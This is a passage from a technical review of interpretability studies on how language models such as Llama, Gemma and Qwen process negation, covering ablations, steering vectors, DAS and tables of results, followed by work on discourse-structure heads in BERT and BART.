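Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested whether the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B uses a signal of this kind in a translation task. They took 150 pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight", and averaged the difference between the two residual streams at one position. Then, while the model translated other sentences, they added or subtracted this average difference in the residual stream at every word of the source sentence.

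Adding it to affirmative English sentences produced a negated translation 94.9% of the time, and subtracting it from negated ones removed the negation 91.0% of the time. A translation counted only if it also kept the rest of the content. Random directions almost never worked. A single sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 13 did nearly as well, at 83.8% and 91.0%. In "He is not happy with the price", this feature is active mainly on the words affected by the negation and much less on "not" itself, as one would expect if earlier layers had passed the negation on to the words it applies to.

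The same feature worked less well on Vietnamese sentences, where it removed the negation only 57.1% of the time. The researchers also amplified the difference to between two and six times its natural size, so they pushed the model harder than an ordinary "not" would. Still, their result makes it likely that the model can act on the separation Zhou and colleagues found at "amphibian".

A trace of "not" at "amphibian" does not yet explain how the model predicts "dog". If "not" only added the same vector to every phrase, that vector would favour the same words each time, so it could not by itself favour "solid" after "not gas" and "America" after "not in Asia". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simple addition is not enough, so later layers must process the combination further.

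### Layer 14

Information about "not an amphibian" still has to reach the last token. To find which layers move it there, Zhou and colleagues applied the attention sink to a few neighbouring layers at a time, again only at the last token. They also kept the attention patterns in all other layers fixed so that other heads could not compensate by attending to different tokens.

In Llama, ablating attention at the last token sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts when the ablated layers were centred near layer 14, but increased it when they were centred near layer 17, where the shortcut is. Ablating much later layers made little difference. Attention at the last token therefore seems to help with negation around layer 14 and interfere with it around layer 17, though the boundary is imprecise because each ablation covered several layers.

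They confirmed the importance of the middle layers in both Llama and Mistral with path patching, a variant of activation patching. They ran the negated prompt but replaced the attention outputs at the last token in a few layers, such as 12 to 14, with those from the affirmative prompt. If a model that had preferred "dog" switched to "frog", they counted this as evidence that those layers mattered.

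Patching alone can't show why the answer changes to "frog", because it both removes the model's information about "not an amphibian" and adds information from a prompt that asks for an amphibian. Using the attention sink removes information without adding any from another prompt, so when the answer changes from "dog" to "frog", the middle layers must have been supplying information needed to produce "dog". This tests necessity more clearly than the experiment on the heads in GPT-2 small.

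Other researchers have reported a similar order of events in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Their workshop paper, *How Language Models Compute Negation*, finds that negation first combines with information about the relation, then reaches the final position in the middle to late layers.

### What the middle layers write

Ablation shows that attention near layer 14 matters, but it does not show whether that attention works by construction or suppression. To distinguish the two, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention output at the last token in layers 10 to 18. If attention works by construction, words compatible with "not gas" should be among those the output raises most. If it works by suppression, words related to "gas" should be among those the output lowers most.

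Some of the results look convincing. When the prompt contained "not gas", attention promoted "solid", and when it contained "not located near the ocean", attention promoted "inland". When the negated phrase concerned Europe, the words that attention suppressed most included "Europeans", "european" and "europe".

To go beyond individual examples, Zhou and colleagues took the ten words that each layer's attention raised most and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, whether any of them was evidence of the negated meaning. It found at least one such word for more than 80% of the prompts. When they repeated the procedure with the words that attention lowered most, the model found evidence of suppression for more than 30%. Both kinds of evidence were most frequent at layer 14. They concluded that Llama uses both mechanisms and that construction plays the larger part.

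The criterion is generous. Nine layers with ten words each give the judge 90 words per prompt, and one match in any layer is enough. If a layer's list has a probability $p$ of containing an acceptable word by accident, and the layers are independent, the probability of at least one accidental match is

$$1 - (1-p)^9$$

With $p = 0.16$, this comes to 79%. A judge that found a spurious match in about one list in six would produce most of the construction result even if attention never wrote anything about the negated meaning. For suppression, an accidental rate of 4% per list would give 31%. Neighbouring layers often write similar words, so real layers are not independent, and this would lower both totals somewhat.

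The rate of such mistakes by the judge is unknown. The judge had instructions to ignore weak connections, stray formatting and words that merely share a topic with the prompt. But they included a worked example in which "Remaining" counted as evidence for "not biodegradable", because something that remains has not decomposed. That connection is loose, and a judge that followed the example would accept others like it.

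Even the more natural matches may reflect topic rather than negation. "America" fits "not in Asia", but a model might raise it just as much after "in Asia", simply because the topic is continents. An antonym head might also turn "gas" into "solid" whether or not the prompt contains "not". The judge was given only words from negated prompts. Giving it the words from the matching "indeed" prompts, and asking the same question about "not gas", would show how often it finds evidence of a negated meaning where there is none.

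Accidental matches explain the peak at layer 14 less well. A lenient judge should be about equally lenient in every layer, but the evidence was most frequent where the ablation had done the most damage. Mistral showed the same pattern. Middle-layer attention therefore likely carries some information about the negated meaning, although the 80% figure is probably too high.

The comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker support for the claim that construction matters more. Many more words fit "not an amphibian" than are closely related to "amphibian", so the judge had more ways to find evidence of construction.

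The method can also miss some kinds of suppression. Suppose a head adds 3 to "frog" on the affirmative prompt but only 0.5 on the negated one. Negation has removed most of the head's contribution, but the logit lens on the negated prompt would not list "frog" among the words the head lowers, because the head still raises it slightly. Yoon and colleagues describe this kind of suppression, in which heads that normally retrieve the original answer attend less to the words they retrieve it from. Comparing each head's output across the two prompts would detect it.

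### From "solid" to an answer

Attention near layer 14 writes words like "solid", but the final answer to a question about elements that are not gases might be "silver". Zhou and colleagues looked for the components of Llama that make this last step. For each one, they calculated how much its output directly favours the right answer over the wrong one, and subtracted the same quantity for the affirmative prompt. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score of a component $x$ is

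$$\mathrm{score}(x) = (x_{\text{not}} - x_{\text{indeed}})\cdot(u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{frog}})$$

where $x_{\text{not}}$ and $x_{\text{indeed}}$ are its outputs on the two prompts, and $u_{\text{dog}}$ and $u_{\text{frog}}$ are the columns of the output matrix for the two answers. If an MLP layer favours "dog" by 0.8 after "not" and favours "frog" by 0.4 after "indeed", its score is 1.2.

They ran a second comparison, between the negated prompt run normally and the same prompt run with the attention sink. MLP layers tended to score highest. They kept those after layer 14 that ranked in the top ten in both comparisons, which left roughly layers 17 to 25. These layers respond both to the word "not" and to the information that attention supplies, as one would expect if they turn that information into an answer.

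Sparse autoencoders split the outputs of these layers into features, some of which were very easy to interpret. For elements that are not gases at room temperature, one feature in layer 22 promoted "metal", "silver" and "metallic". For operating systems that are not open source, one in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The words that such features suppressed were mostly uninterpretable, which Zhou and colleagues see as further evidence that construction is stronger than suppression.

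To find these examples, the researchers checked around 50 features for each of about 20 prompts, or roughly 1,000 in total. Only 13 features were interpretable, spread over 8 of the prompts. For the other prompts, the features made no sense, or the part of the output that the autoencoder failed to reproduce accounted for the whole effect. Interpreting the features also doesn't show that the answer depends on them. The researchers could have tested this by switching off the "metal" feature and checking whether "silver" became less likely.

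Even a feature that passed this test might not be specific to negation. The feature that raises "metal" and "silver" could be just as active after "Here is a list of metals:". The negation would then matter earlier, by determining which features become active.

The comparison with the logit lens fits the idea that late MLP layers complete the answer. Removing only late attention raised Llama's accuracy to 67.8%, but the logit lens, which leaves out both late attention and late MLP layers, reached at most 53.6%. Some of this gap may arise because the logit lens often reads a model's middle layers poorly.

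### Whole layers and single heads

Zhou and colleagues refer to "shortcut attention heads", but most of their interventions act on the attention of whole layers. Each attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, so replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 14 changes 96 heads at once. The attention sink from layer 17 onwards affects 512 heads, half of the model's total. The sharp drop near layer 14 could be due to one head, a dozen heads acting together, or a group in which some heads help with negation and others hinder it.

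Their results are therefore much stronger evidence for a stage of processing than for a negation head. The stage proved necessary under two kinds of intervention and in two models, whereas the evidence for L5H11 in GPT-2 small and L8H4 in BERT is weaker. A natural next step would be to apply the attention sink to the heads in layers 12 to 16 one at a time, which would also show whether any of Llama's antonym heads take part.

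The stage probably isn't specific to negation either. When Zhou and colleagues varied the layer where the attention sink started, accuracy on affirmative prompts came close to normal only once the start reached about the layer where accuracy on negated prompts was highest. Earlier starts lowered it, so the attention that the model needs before layer 17 also helps with affirmative prompts. The same heads may bring "an amphibian" to the last token in affirmative prompts and "not an amphibian" in negated ones. In that case, the heads that combine "not" with "amphibian" in the first few layers would be better candidates for negation heads than those near layer 14, but the only evidence for them so far comes from a probe.

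All the prompts contain an explicit "not", usually a few words before the end. Zhou and colleagues did not test words that negate without "not", such as "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". In "unhappy", the negation is part of the word, so Llama may depend much less on attention to combine the negation with what it negates.

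## Gemma 3 and Qwen: how models answer "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Almost any city is a right answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", yet chat models often reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues measured how often this happens in eight models, then looked inside four of them for the parts that change the answer when a model gets it right. They worked mostly on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 48 layers. Their experiments go down to single heads, while those on Llama and Mistral in the previous section mostly acted on whole layers.

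### 105,048 questions with a negation added

The questions come from six existing datasets: two of general knowledge, two of reasoning about invented people and places, and two about pictures. A program added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question, so "What is the capital of India?" also appears as "What is by no means the capital of India?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that each new question was grammatical, had one clear reading and negated the whole original question. It rejected 21,708 of 126,756 pairs, which left 105,048. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which also turns the question into one about time.

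The main measure is the answer change rate, the share of questions for which the negation changed the model's answer. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the negation.

| Model | Correct without negation (%) | Answer change rate (%) | Changed answers of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
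| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

Llama and OLMo take only text, so their averages leave out the two picture datasets. Larger versions of Gemma did better, but even the best model in the table repeated its original answer more than a third of the time. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always in the right category, such as another city in place of Madrid.

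Models were more likely to repeat the original answer to the negated question when they were more confident of it, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. They also tended to give one answer more often than others to negated questions of each type. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country, it is especially likely to answer wrongly when the country is France. Yoon and colleagues call this negation bias. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset they compared, the answer change rate was lower for questions whose original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions of that type.

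They argue that a model that first recalled "Madrid" and then ruled it out, as some theories say people do, should do better when it is more confident in "Madrid". The inference is reasonable, but the questions are strange. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a chat model might treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. The checks covered grammar and meaning but deliberately left out whether anyone would ask such a question. The failure rates may therefore overstate how badly these models handle negation in ordinary text.

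### From "not" to the last token

To trace what happens when the answer does change, Yoon and colleagues used 1,540 pairs on which Gemma 3 12B had given a suitable alternative. They measured the gap $g$ between the log-probabilities of the new answer and the original one, such as "Paris" and "Madrid". An intervention on the negated prompt then gets a score for how far it moves this gap back to its value without the negation:

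$$\text{gap shift} = \frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{after intervention}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the gap is 2 with "not" and −6 without it, a difference of 8. If an intervention lowers the gap with "not" from 2 to 0.8, the gap shift is 1.2 divided by 8, or 15%.

The interventions were a finer form of activation patching. Each one replaced what the heads in four layers read from one group of words and left the rest of those heads' output unchanged. The table gives the largest effect for each route, with layers counted from 0.

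| Route | Layers | Gap shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1 |
| From "the capital of" to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| From other words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| From "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6 |
| Directly from "not" to the last token | not given | 1.3 |

Very little information moves directly from "not" to the last token, where the model forms its answer. The negation seems to reach the words that name the answer's category ("the capital of") in the early layers and move on from there in the middle layers. This is a plausible reading of the order of the peaks, but each row comes from a separate experiment, so the table does not prove that one step feeds the next. The other words in the prompt also carry as much information to the last token as the category words do.

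Further tests showed that the route from "Spain" works differently, mainly by changing how much the heads attend to "Spain". The information the heads could read there stayed much the same.

### The negation signal

If negation changes the last token's vector in much the same way for every question, the change cannot contain the new answer. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the change is similar across questions by subtracting the vector for each original prompt from the vector for its negated version. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, these differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, where a value of 1 would indicate that they all pointed in the same direction. They call this shared direction the negation signal.

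Next they subtracted the mean difference from the last token's vector in the negated prompts. At layer 24, this raised the share of prompts that got the original answer from 4.6% to 41.8%, with a gap shift of 24.6%. The most effective setting gave the original answer in 48.6% of cases. The intervention changed only one position in one layer, but the outputs of later attention and MLP layers also moved back towards their values on the original prompts. This suggests that the parts of the model that select a new answer respond to this signal.

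Among the other models, a single shared direction explains much of the behavior of Gemma, some of Llama's and little of Qwen's. In Gemma 3 4B, subtracting the signal at layer 18 raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1%. At layer 24, the share was almost unchanged in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B (19.6% before and 19.7% after) and rose only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B, with a gap shift of 0.5%. Layer 24 was a poor choice for both models, because a scan of all layers found the largest effects at layer 13 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. In a later test on general-knowledge questions, subtracting the signal produced a gap shift of 21.0% at layer 14 in Llama, but only 5.0% at layer 16 in Qwen.

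The signal may also include more than negation. It appeared for four different negating expressions, so it is not a response to a single word. But every negated prompt has an extra or altered word and is an odder question than the original. Adding a word such as "currently" to the original questions would show how much of the shared direction comes from the insertion alone.

### Choosing heads and neurons

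Yoon and colleagues then searched the layers after the signal for parts that respond to it. They ranked attention heads by how much negation changed their attention from the last token. For the MLP layers they ranked neurons, the single numbers from which an MLP layer builds its output. A neuron's score was the change in its activation multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that activation favors the new answer over the original:

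$$S_j = \Delta m_j \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial m_j}$$

The effect is much more concentrated in neurons than in heads. The top 1% of neurons had 39.7% of the total positive score, while the top 1% of heads had only 4.1% of the total change in attention. The two scores measure different things, but the low figure for heads gives little reason to expect that one or two negation heads account for most of the effect.

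To test the selected parts, they reset them to their values from the original prompt while the model answered the negated one.

| Parts reset | Gemma 3 12B, gap shift (%) | Gemma 3 4B, gap shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| Five random heads | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| 256 selected neurons | 24.7 | 22.0 |
| 256 random neurons | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Selected heads and neurons | 35.2 | 36.5 |

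In the larger model, five heads out of several hundred account for about a fifth of the change that negation makes, ten times as much as random heads from the same layers. The smaller model's result is less impressive because random heads produce two fifths of the selected heads' effect.

They also ran the reverse test on Gemma 3 12B, subtracting the negation signal and then setting the selected heads and neurons back to the values they have under negation. Resetting them lowered the share of original answers from 56.6% to 17.4%, so these parts can restore most of the effect of the missing signal. This is stronger evidence than the necessity test alone. The same procedure lowered the share from 21.3% to 13.6% in Llama and from 11.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. In all four models, it worked better than restoring random parts.

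Yoon and colleagues sort the parts into three types. Some heads stop retrieving the original answer, others retrieve its category, and the neurons favor one alternative within that category.

### L31H13, a head that negation turns down

L31H13 in Gemma 3 12B is the clearest example of a head that stops retrieving the answer when a question is negated. On a question without negation, it gives more than a third of its attention to words like "Spain", which carry the information needed to find the answer. For many kinds of question, its output then makes the answer more likely. Negation reduces its attention to those words.

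| Outcome on the negated question | Attention without negation (%) | Attention with negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | 36.3 | 8.6 |
| Original answer repeated | 38.1 | 17.2 |

These averages come from 1,272 pairs based on 400 general-knowledge questions. The head's attention to "Spain" starts at about the same level in both groups, but twice as much of it remains when the model goes on to repeat "Madrid". Question difficulty is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the difference also appears between versions of the same question. For 150 of the questions, the model succeeded with some negating expressions and failed with others. The head's attention averaged 8.5% in the successful versions and 16.2% in the failed ones.

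L31H13 is a fact-retrieval head, not a negation head, and negation reduces its contribution. The reduction probably comes through its QK circuit, since the attention weights change while the information at "Spain" stays much the same. The negation signal at the last token, where the head forms its query, is a likely cause. These experiments don't show that the head responds specifically to negation. Its attention to "Spain" might fall just as far if the question asked for something other than a fact about Spain.

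L31H13 also has very little effect by itself, perhaps because other heads retrieve the same fact. Its attention to words like "Spain" falls sharply, but resetting just what it reads from those words made the original answer only about 14% more likely and shifted the gap by 0.8%.

### Category heads and favorite answers

The heads that reportedly retrieve the category attend more to words like "the capital of" when the question is negated. The logit lens shows that the output of L26H3 on a question about color promotes "color", "colour" and "pigment", which relate to the category but don't name a particular color. Such a head could help the model still answer with a color when the pathway that produces "red" has weakened.

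These heads are not cleanly separated from the ones that retrieve answers. Removing L25H8 from a negated prompt made the original answer about 4.3 times as likely and reduced the alternative to 0.6 times its earlier probability. If L25H8 simply supported the whole category, both should have become less likely. In a sample of 36 questions, its average support for answers from the category was also slightly lower with negation (0.069) than without it (0.081). L25H8 may attend to the category words, but it also appears to suppress the original answer. The five heads in the earlier test include both L25H8 and L31H13, so their combined gap shift of 21.4% cannot be attributed to either type alone.

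The neurons are thought to choose the alternative answer. Resetting the 256 selected neurons weakened the model's preference for its new answer over others in the same category. Their output tends to favor the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. This could cause negation bias, because neurons that favor "Paris" for every negated capital question would push the model toward a correct answer for Spain but a wrong one for France.

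But these neurons also strongly suppress the original answer. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation makes in them, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26, and that of the alternative fell by 1.06. "Paris" gained on "Madrid" mostly because "Madrid" fell further. The best neurons also vary with the type of question. On average, the best 256 for a single type included only 21.5% of the best 256 overall.

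### Swapping part of a vector with Distributed Alignment Search

If the three types work as described, negation should leave the category of the answer alone and change the preference within it. Yoon and colleagues checked this with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. Instead of replacing an entire vector, DAS uses training to find a few directions within it, and replaces only the part that lies along them:

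$$\tilde{h} = h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector for one prompt, $h'$ is the vector for another, and the columns of $U$ are the learned directions. Suppose there is a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), and that $h$ is (3, 1) and $h'$ is (1, 5). The component along this direction is 2.6 for $h$ and 4.6 for $h'$. The swap therefore adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to $h$, giving (4.2, 2.6), and leaves the component of $h$ at right angles to the direction unchanged.

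They trained two sets of four directions on questions without negation. Swapping the vector's components along the first set, the preference directions, between a question about Spain and one about France had to change the answer from "Madrid" to "Paris". Swapping along the second set, the category directions, had to change the category of the answer, for instance from a city to a sport, but not to any particular answer. They then compared original and negated prompts, and found that negation moved the vector along the preference directions but little along the category directions. Within a category, negation tended to move the vector the same way, towards the model's favorite answer under negation, even when the original answers differed.

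This fits the evidence from the neurons, but it depends on the model itself using the learned directions. There is reason to doubt that it uses the category directions, because in three of the four models, swapping the four directions had a larger effect than swapping the entire vector. Swapping the directions scored 141.6% in Llama and 103.5% in Qwen, compared with 62.2% and 67.9% for swapping the entire vector. Yoon and colleagues warn that the full swap is not an upper limit, since it can also change other useful information.

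Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a reason to be more wary in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where they prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 1.207, the rest must have an effect of −0.207. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without being a purer representation of anything. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect tends to select such parts, and Yoon and colleagues trained their directions this way, to make the target answers as likely as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared.

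DAS can also succeed through a route that the model never normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models, and these routes stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Liu and Chen then trained DAS on a task about "he" and "she". For the three kinds of route that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted routes. Unaltered models may have few such routes. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of the problem in GPT-2 and Pythia models, but in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task relied on unusual later activity when they kept DAS away from the directions that normally carry the information.

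The evidence for the preference directions is stronger. In Gemma 3 12B, their effect was 32% to 38%, compared with 62% to 86% for the full swap and almost nothing for random directions. They seem to influence which answer the model prefers, though they leave out much of what determines it.

### When the answer is still "Madrid"

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models fail because the correction is present but too weak. They tested this on questions where each model had repeated its original answer, strengthening the correction in two ways. In one test, they removed everything that five answer-retrieving heads, including L31H13, read from words like "Spain". In the other, they doubled the change that negation makes in the 256 neurons. The table shows how often each model still gave the original answer. Before either change, the rate was 100%.

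| Model | Head contributions removed (%) | Neuron changes doubled (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 |

The neurons clearly have a larger effect than the heads. Doubling the neurons' changes fixed about two in five failures in three of the models. Removing the heads' contributions fixed only about one in twenty failures in Gemma 3 12B, even though this reduces them more than negation does: when the model succeeds, L31H13 still gives 8.6% of its attention to words like "Spain". The attention that L31H13 keeps on "Spain" in failed cases is therefore more a sign of failure than a cause of it.

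In all four models, these heads also gave the original answer less support on average on the questions that failed than on the others. The difference was clear in Gemma 3 4B (0.276 compared with 1.187 in log-probability). If the failures happened because the heads retrieved the original answer too strongly, their support should have been greater on those questions. Yoon and colleagues accept that they have not shown that stronger retrieval causes the failures. Their claim that the correction is too weak is better supported for the neurons than for the heads, and more than half the failures remained even with the combined intervention.

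### Training a stronger correction

The paper ends with a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which enlarges the change that negation already makes. It takes the model's logits for the original and negated questions and extends the difference between them:

$$\text{target} = \text{logit}_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(\text{logit}_{\text{negated}} - \text{logit}_{\text{original}})$$

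Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 20 and "Paris" 14 on the original question, and adding "not" changes these to 17 and 15, so "Madrid" still leads. ALiT raises $\beta$ until another answer leads by as much as "Madrid" did on the original question, which was 6. With $\beta = 3$, the targets are 11 for "Madrid" and 17 for "Paris". A more confident original answer has a larger lead, so ALiT corrects it more strongly.

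After training on one of the general-knowledge datasets, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 96.6% of that dataset's test questions, up from 58.1%. On the other five datasets the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. At least 97% of the changed answers were of the right kind, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers achieved similar rates, but the model came to rely on very few answers, and the measure of answer diversity fell from 90.9 to 8.0 on the training dataset. When the right answer to the original question was also the one the model was biased toward, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. ALiT reached 67.1% on the remaining questions, so the bias remains after training. Both ALiT figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%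 unless the breakdown weights the datasets differently.

ALiT's success provides little evidence for or against L31H13, or any other part, being responsible for the failures. The method changes the model's outputs without reference to particular heads or neurons, so it could work just as well if the explanation of the failures were wrong.

### A second study of factual negation

The workshop study *How Language Models Compute Negation* traced pairs of original and negated factual prompts in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 and reached much the same account. In this account, negation combines with the relation ("the capital of") and reaches the final position. Later layers then move the model away from the original answer, partly by reducing attention to the subject, such as "Spain". The study rejects the idea that negation works as a late switch that flips the answer at the final position.

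The fall in attention to the subject matches what happens in L31H13, and the combination with the relation matches the early route through the category words. The study also places the weakness in the same part of the process. The models have access to the negation, but it has to alter several stages of an existing system for recalling facts. Since both studies rely heavily on Gemma 3 and recent Qwen models, their agreement is better evidence about these families than about language models in general.

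### Do the prompts explain the disagreement?

*How Language Models Process Negation* concluded that Llama and Mistral mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase, and that suppression plays a smaller role. In Gemma, weaker retrieval and the neurons' suppression of the original answer are much more prominent. The prompts could explain much of this difference. "What is the capital of Spain?" has one answer, stored as a fact about Spain, and nearly any other city will do once the question is negated. A model can succeed by recalling that fact less strongly and giving a default city instead. "An animal that is not an amphibian" is harder, because frogs, toads and newts are all wrong. A model that only stopped recalling "frog" could easily answer "toad", so it needs to use information about amphibians to choose an animal outside the group.

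Yet the evidence for construction may partly reflect favorite answers too. Zhou and colleagues found that attention promoted "solid" after "not gas" and "America" after "not in Asia". These phrases call for different kinds of answer, so a model with one default answer for states of matter and another for places would produce both results without representing either negated phrase. Yoon and colleagues used many questions of the same type with different original answers, and found that the model's preference moved in much the same direction each time. The equivalent test for construction would compare "not gas" with "not solid". If the model represents the negated phrase, attention should not promote "solid" after "not solid".

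Although their terms differ, the two accounts also agree that "not" first affects the negated words or the words around them, that attention brings the result to the last token in the middle layers, and that MLP layers favor particular answers. The negation signal had its largest effect at layer 13 (counting from 0) of the chat version of Llama, within about one layer of where Zhou and colleagues found attention mattered most in the base version. They attribute failures to late attention that promotes the original answer, and a head that still attends to "Spain" after a negation is a plausible source. But removing five such heads from the chat version fixed only 2.8% of its failures. If late attention to the negated words is a major cause of failures there, it must be spread over many more heads.

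Tariq and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B with made-up words, and their results are another reason to think the task matters. The model had no stored facts about these words, so it could not have reached the right logical answers by reducing fact retrieval. All these models could have a general marker for negation in their early layers, like the features in that study, and the prompt could determine how the later layers use it.

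The differences in prompts are therefore a good explanation, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the models and methods. Zhou and colleagues used base models and focused on Llama and Mistral, while Yoon and colleagues used chat models and did most of their work on heads in Gemma. A direct test would be to run the amphibian prompts through Gemma 3 12B and measure the attention of L31H13. If the prompts are the reason, the head's attention to "amphibian" should fall much less than its attention to "Spain" does.

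## BERT, BART and GPT-2: heads that reflect the structure of a discussion

Much of the indirect evidence on topic shifts comes from research on discourse structure, or how the sentences of a text or the turns of a conversation attach to one another. Several studies have looked for heads whose attention follows these attachments. Such a head might also respond when the topic changes, although discourse structure and topic are different.

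### Discourse relations and topics

Linguists who study discourse split a text into short units, usually clauses, and label how the units relate. One widely used system, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), joins all the units of a document into a single tree. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* lists 32 relations. In an elaboration relation, one unit adds detail to another, as in "The hotel was cheap. Breakfast cost two euros." In a contrast relation, two units describe situations that are alike in most respects, and the writer compares them on a difference, as in "The hotel was cheap, but the hostel was expensive."

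Both examples keep to one subject, places to stay. "The hotel was cheap. Anyway, did you feed the cat?" changes the subject. RST can fit even this into the tree, because its Joint relation sets no conditions on the units it links. An RST tree therefore has no gap where the subject changes.

*Unsupervised Mutual Learning of Discourse Parsing and Topic Segmentation in Dialogue* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats links between turns and changes of topic as separate structures. Links are far more common. In one collection of chats, a conversation has about 10 messages and 11 links. In another, it has about 15 turns and 3.5 topic shifts, so roughly one turn in four starts a new topic. Xu and colleagues found no dataset that labels both, which makes it hard to check whether a head that follows the links also marks the shifts. Their system uses attention in BART for the links but gets its topic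 scores from two other encoders, which rate how similar and how coherent a pair of turns is. A head that summarises recent words could track the topic without following any of the links.

### From an attention matrix to a tree

In *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Huber and Carenini (2022) built a discourse tree from each head in BERT-base and in the encoder of BART-large. BART is a Facebook model with an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes one. The BART-large encoder has 12 layers of 16 heads, or 192 in all.

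BERT can read only 512 tokens at once and BART 1,024, so Huber and Carenini moved a window through each document one token at a time and averaged the attention weights where the windows overlapped. They then averaged the weights between every two units, in both directions, to get one score per pair. The last step follows Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021), in *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, who assumed that units with strong attention between them belong close together in the tree. For a tree made of links between units, this amounts to

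$$S_{ij} = \text{average attention between units } i \text{ and } j, \qquad T^{*} = \arg\max_{T} \sum_{(i,j)\in T} S_{ij}$$

where $T$ is any tree that connects all the units without crossing links.

Take a chat of four turns: (1) "Does anyone have clay?" (2) "No." (3) "I have some." (4) "I'll give you wood for it." Turns 2 and 3 both answer turn 1, and turn 4 responds to turn 3. Suppose a head gives these scores:

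| | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Turn 2 | | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Turn 3 | | | 0.25 |

The best tree links 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 3 to 4, for a total of 0.75, and all three links are right. Linking each turn to the one before it totals only 0.67, but it gets two of the three links right without using attention, so it is a strong baseline.

Huber and Carenini also built trees that group neighbouring units into larger and larger blocks. They compared both kinds of tree with those that human annotators drew for 38 Wall Street Journal articles and 20 documents of mixed genres. The table gives the percentage of groupings or links that matched.

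| Source of the tree | Groupings, news | Links, news | Links, mixed genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head in BERT | 35.7 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| Best head in BART | 39.1 | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| Best head in BERT with random weights | 25.5 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| Simple pattern (nested blocks or a chain) | 9.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| Parser trained on annotated trees (2017) | 72.0 | 71.2 | 56.7 |

The simple pattern, which scores 9.3, is a poor baseline for the grouping scores, since even a BERT with random weights reaches 25.5. The random network is a fairer comparison because its score also comes from the best of 144 heads on the test documents. Training raises BERT's score about 10 points above the random network's.

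For links, the random network does badly and the chain is the stronger baseline. BERT's best head beats the chain by 4.9 points on news and 3.5 on mixed genres, but BART's beats it by only 1.3 and 0.1. The wide margin over simple baselines that Huber and Carenini report holds only for groupings. The link trees also resembled the chain more than they resembled the annotators' trees or a trained parser's. The best link heads may therefore do little more than connect neighbouring pieces of text. Zhao and Bethard used a regression to separate the effect of distance from that of negation scope in BERT's L8H4, but nobody has done the equivalent for these heads.

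The trained parser performs far better than any single head, and better parsers now exist. Maekawa, Hirao and colleagues (2024), in *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing*, set new records with a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But a parser's performance shows how much of the structure a system can learn to predict from annotated examples, not how much of it one head's attention already contains.

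### The same heads after fine-tuning

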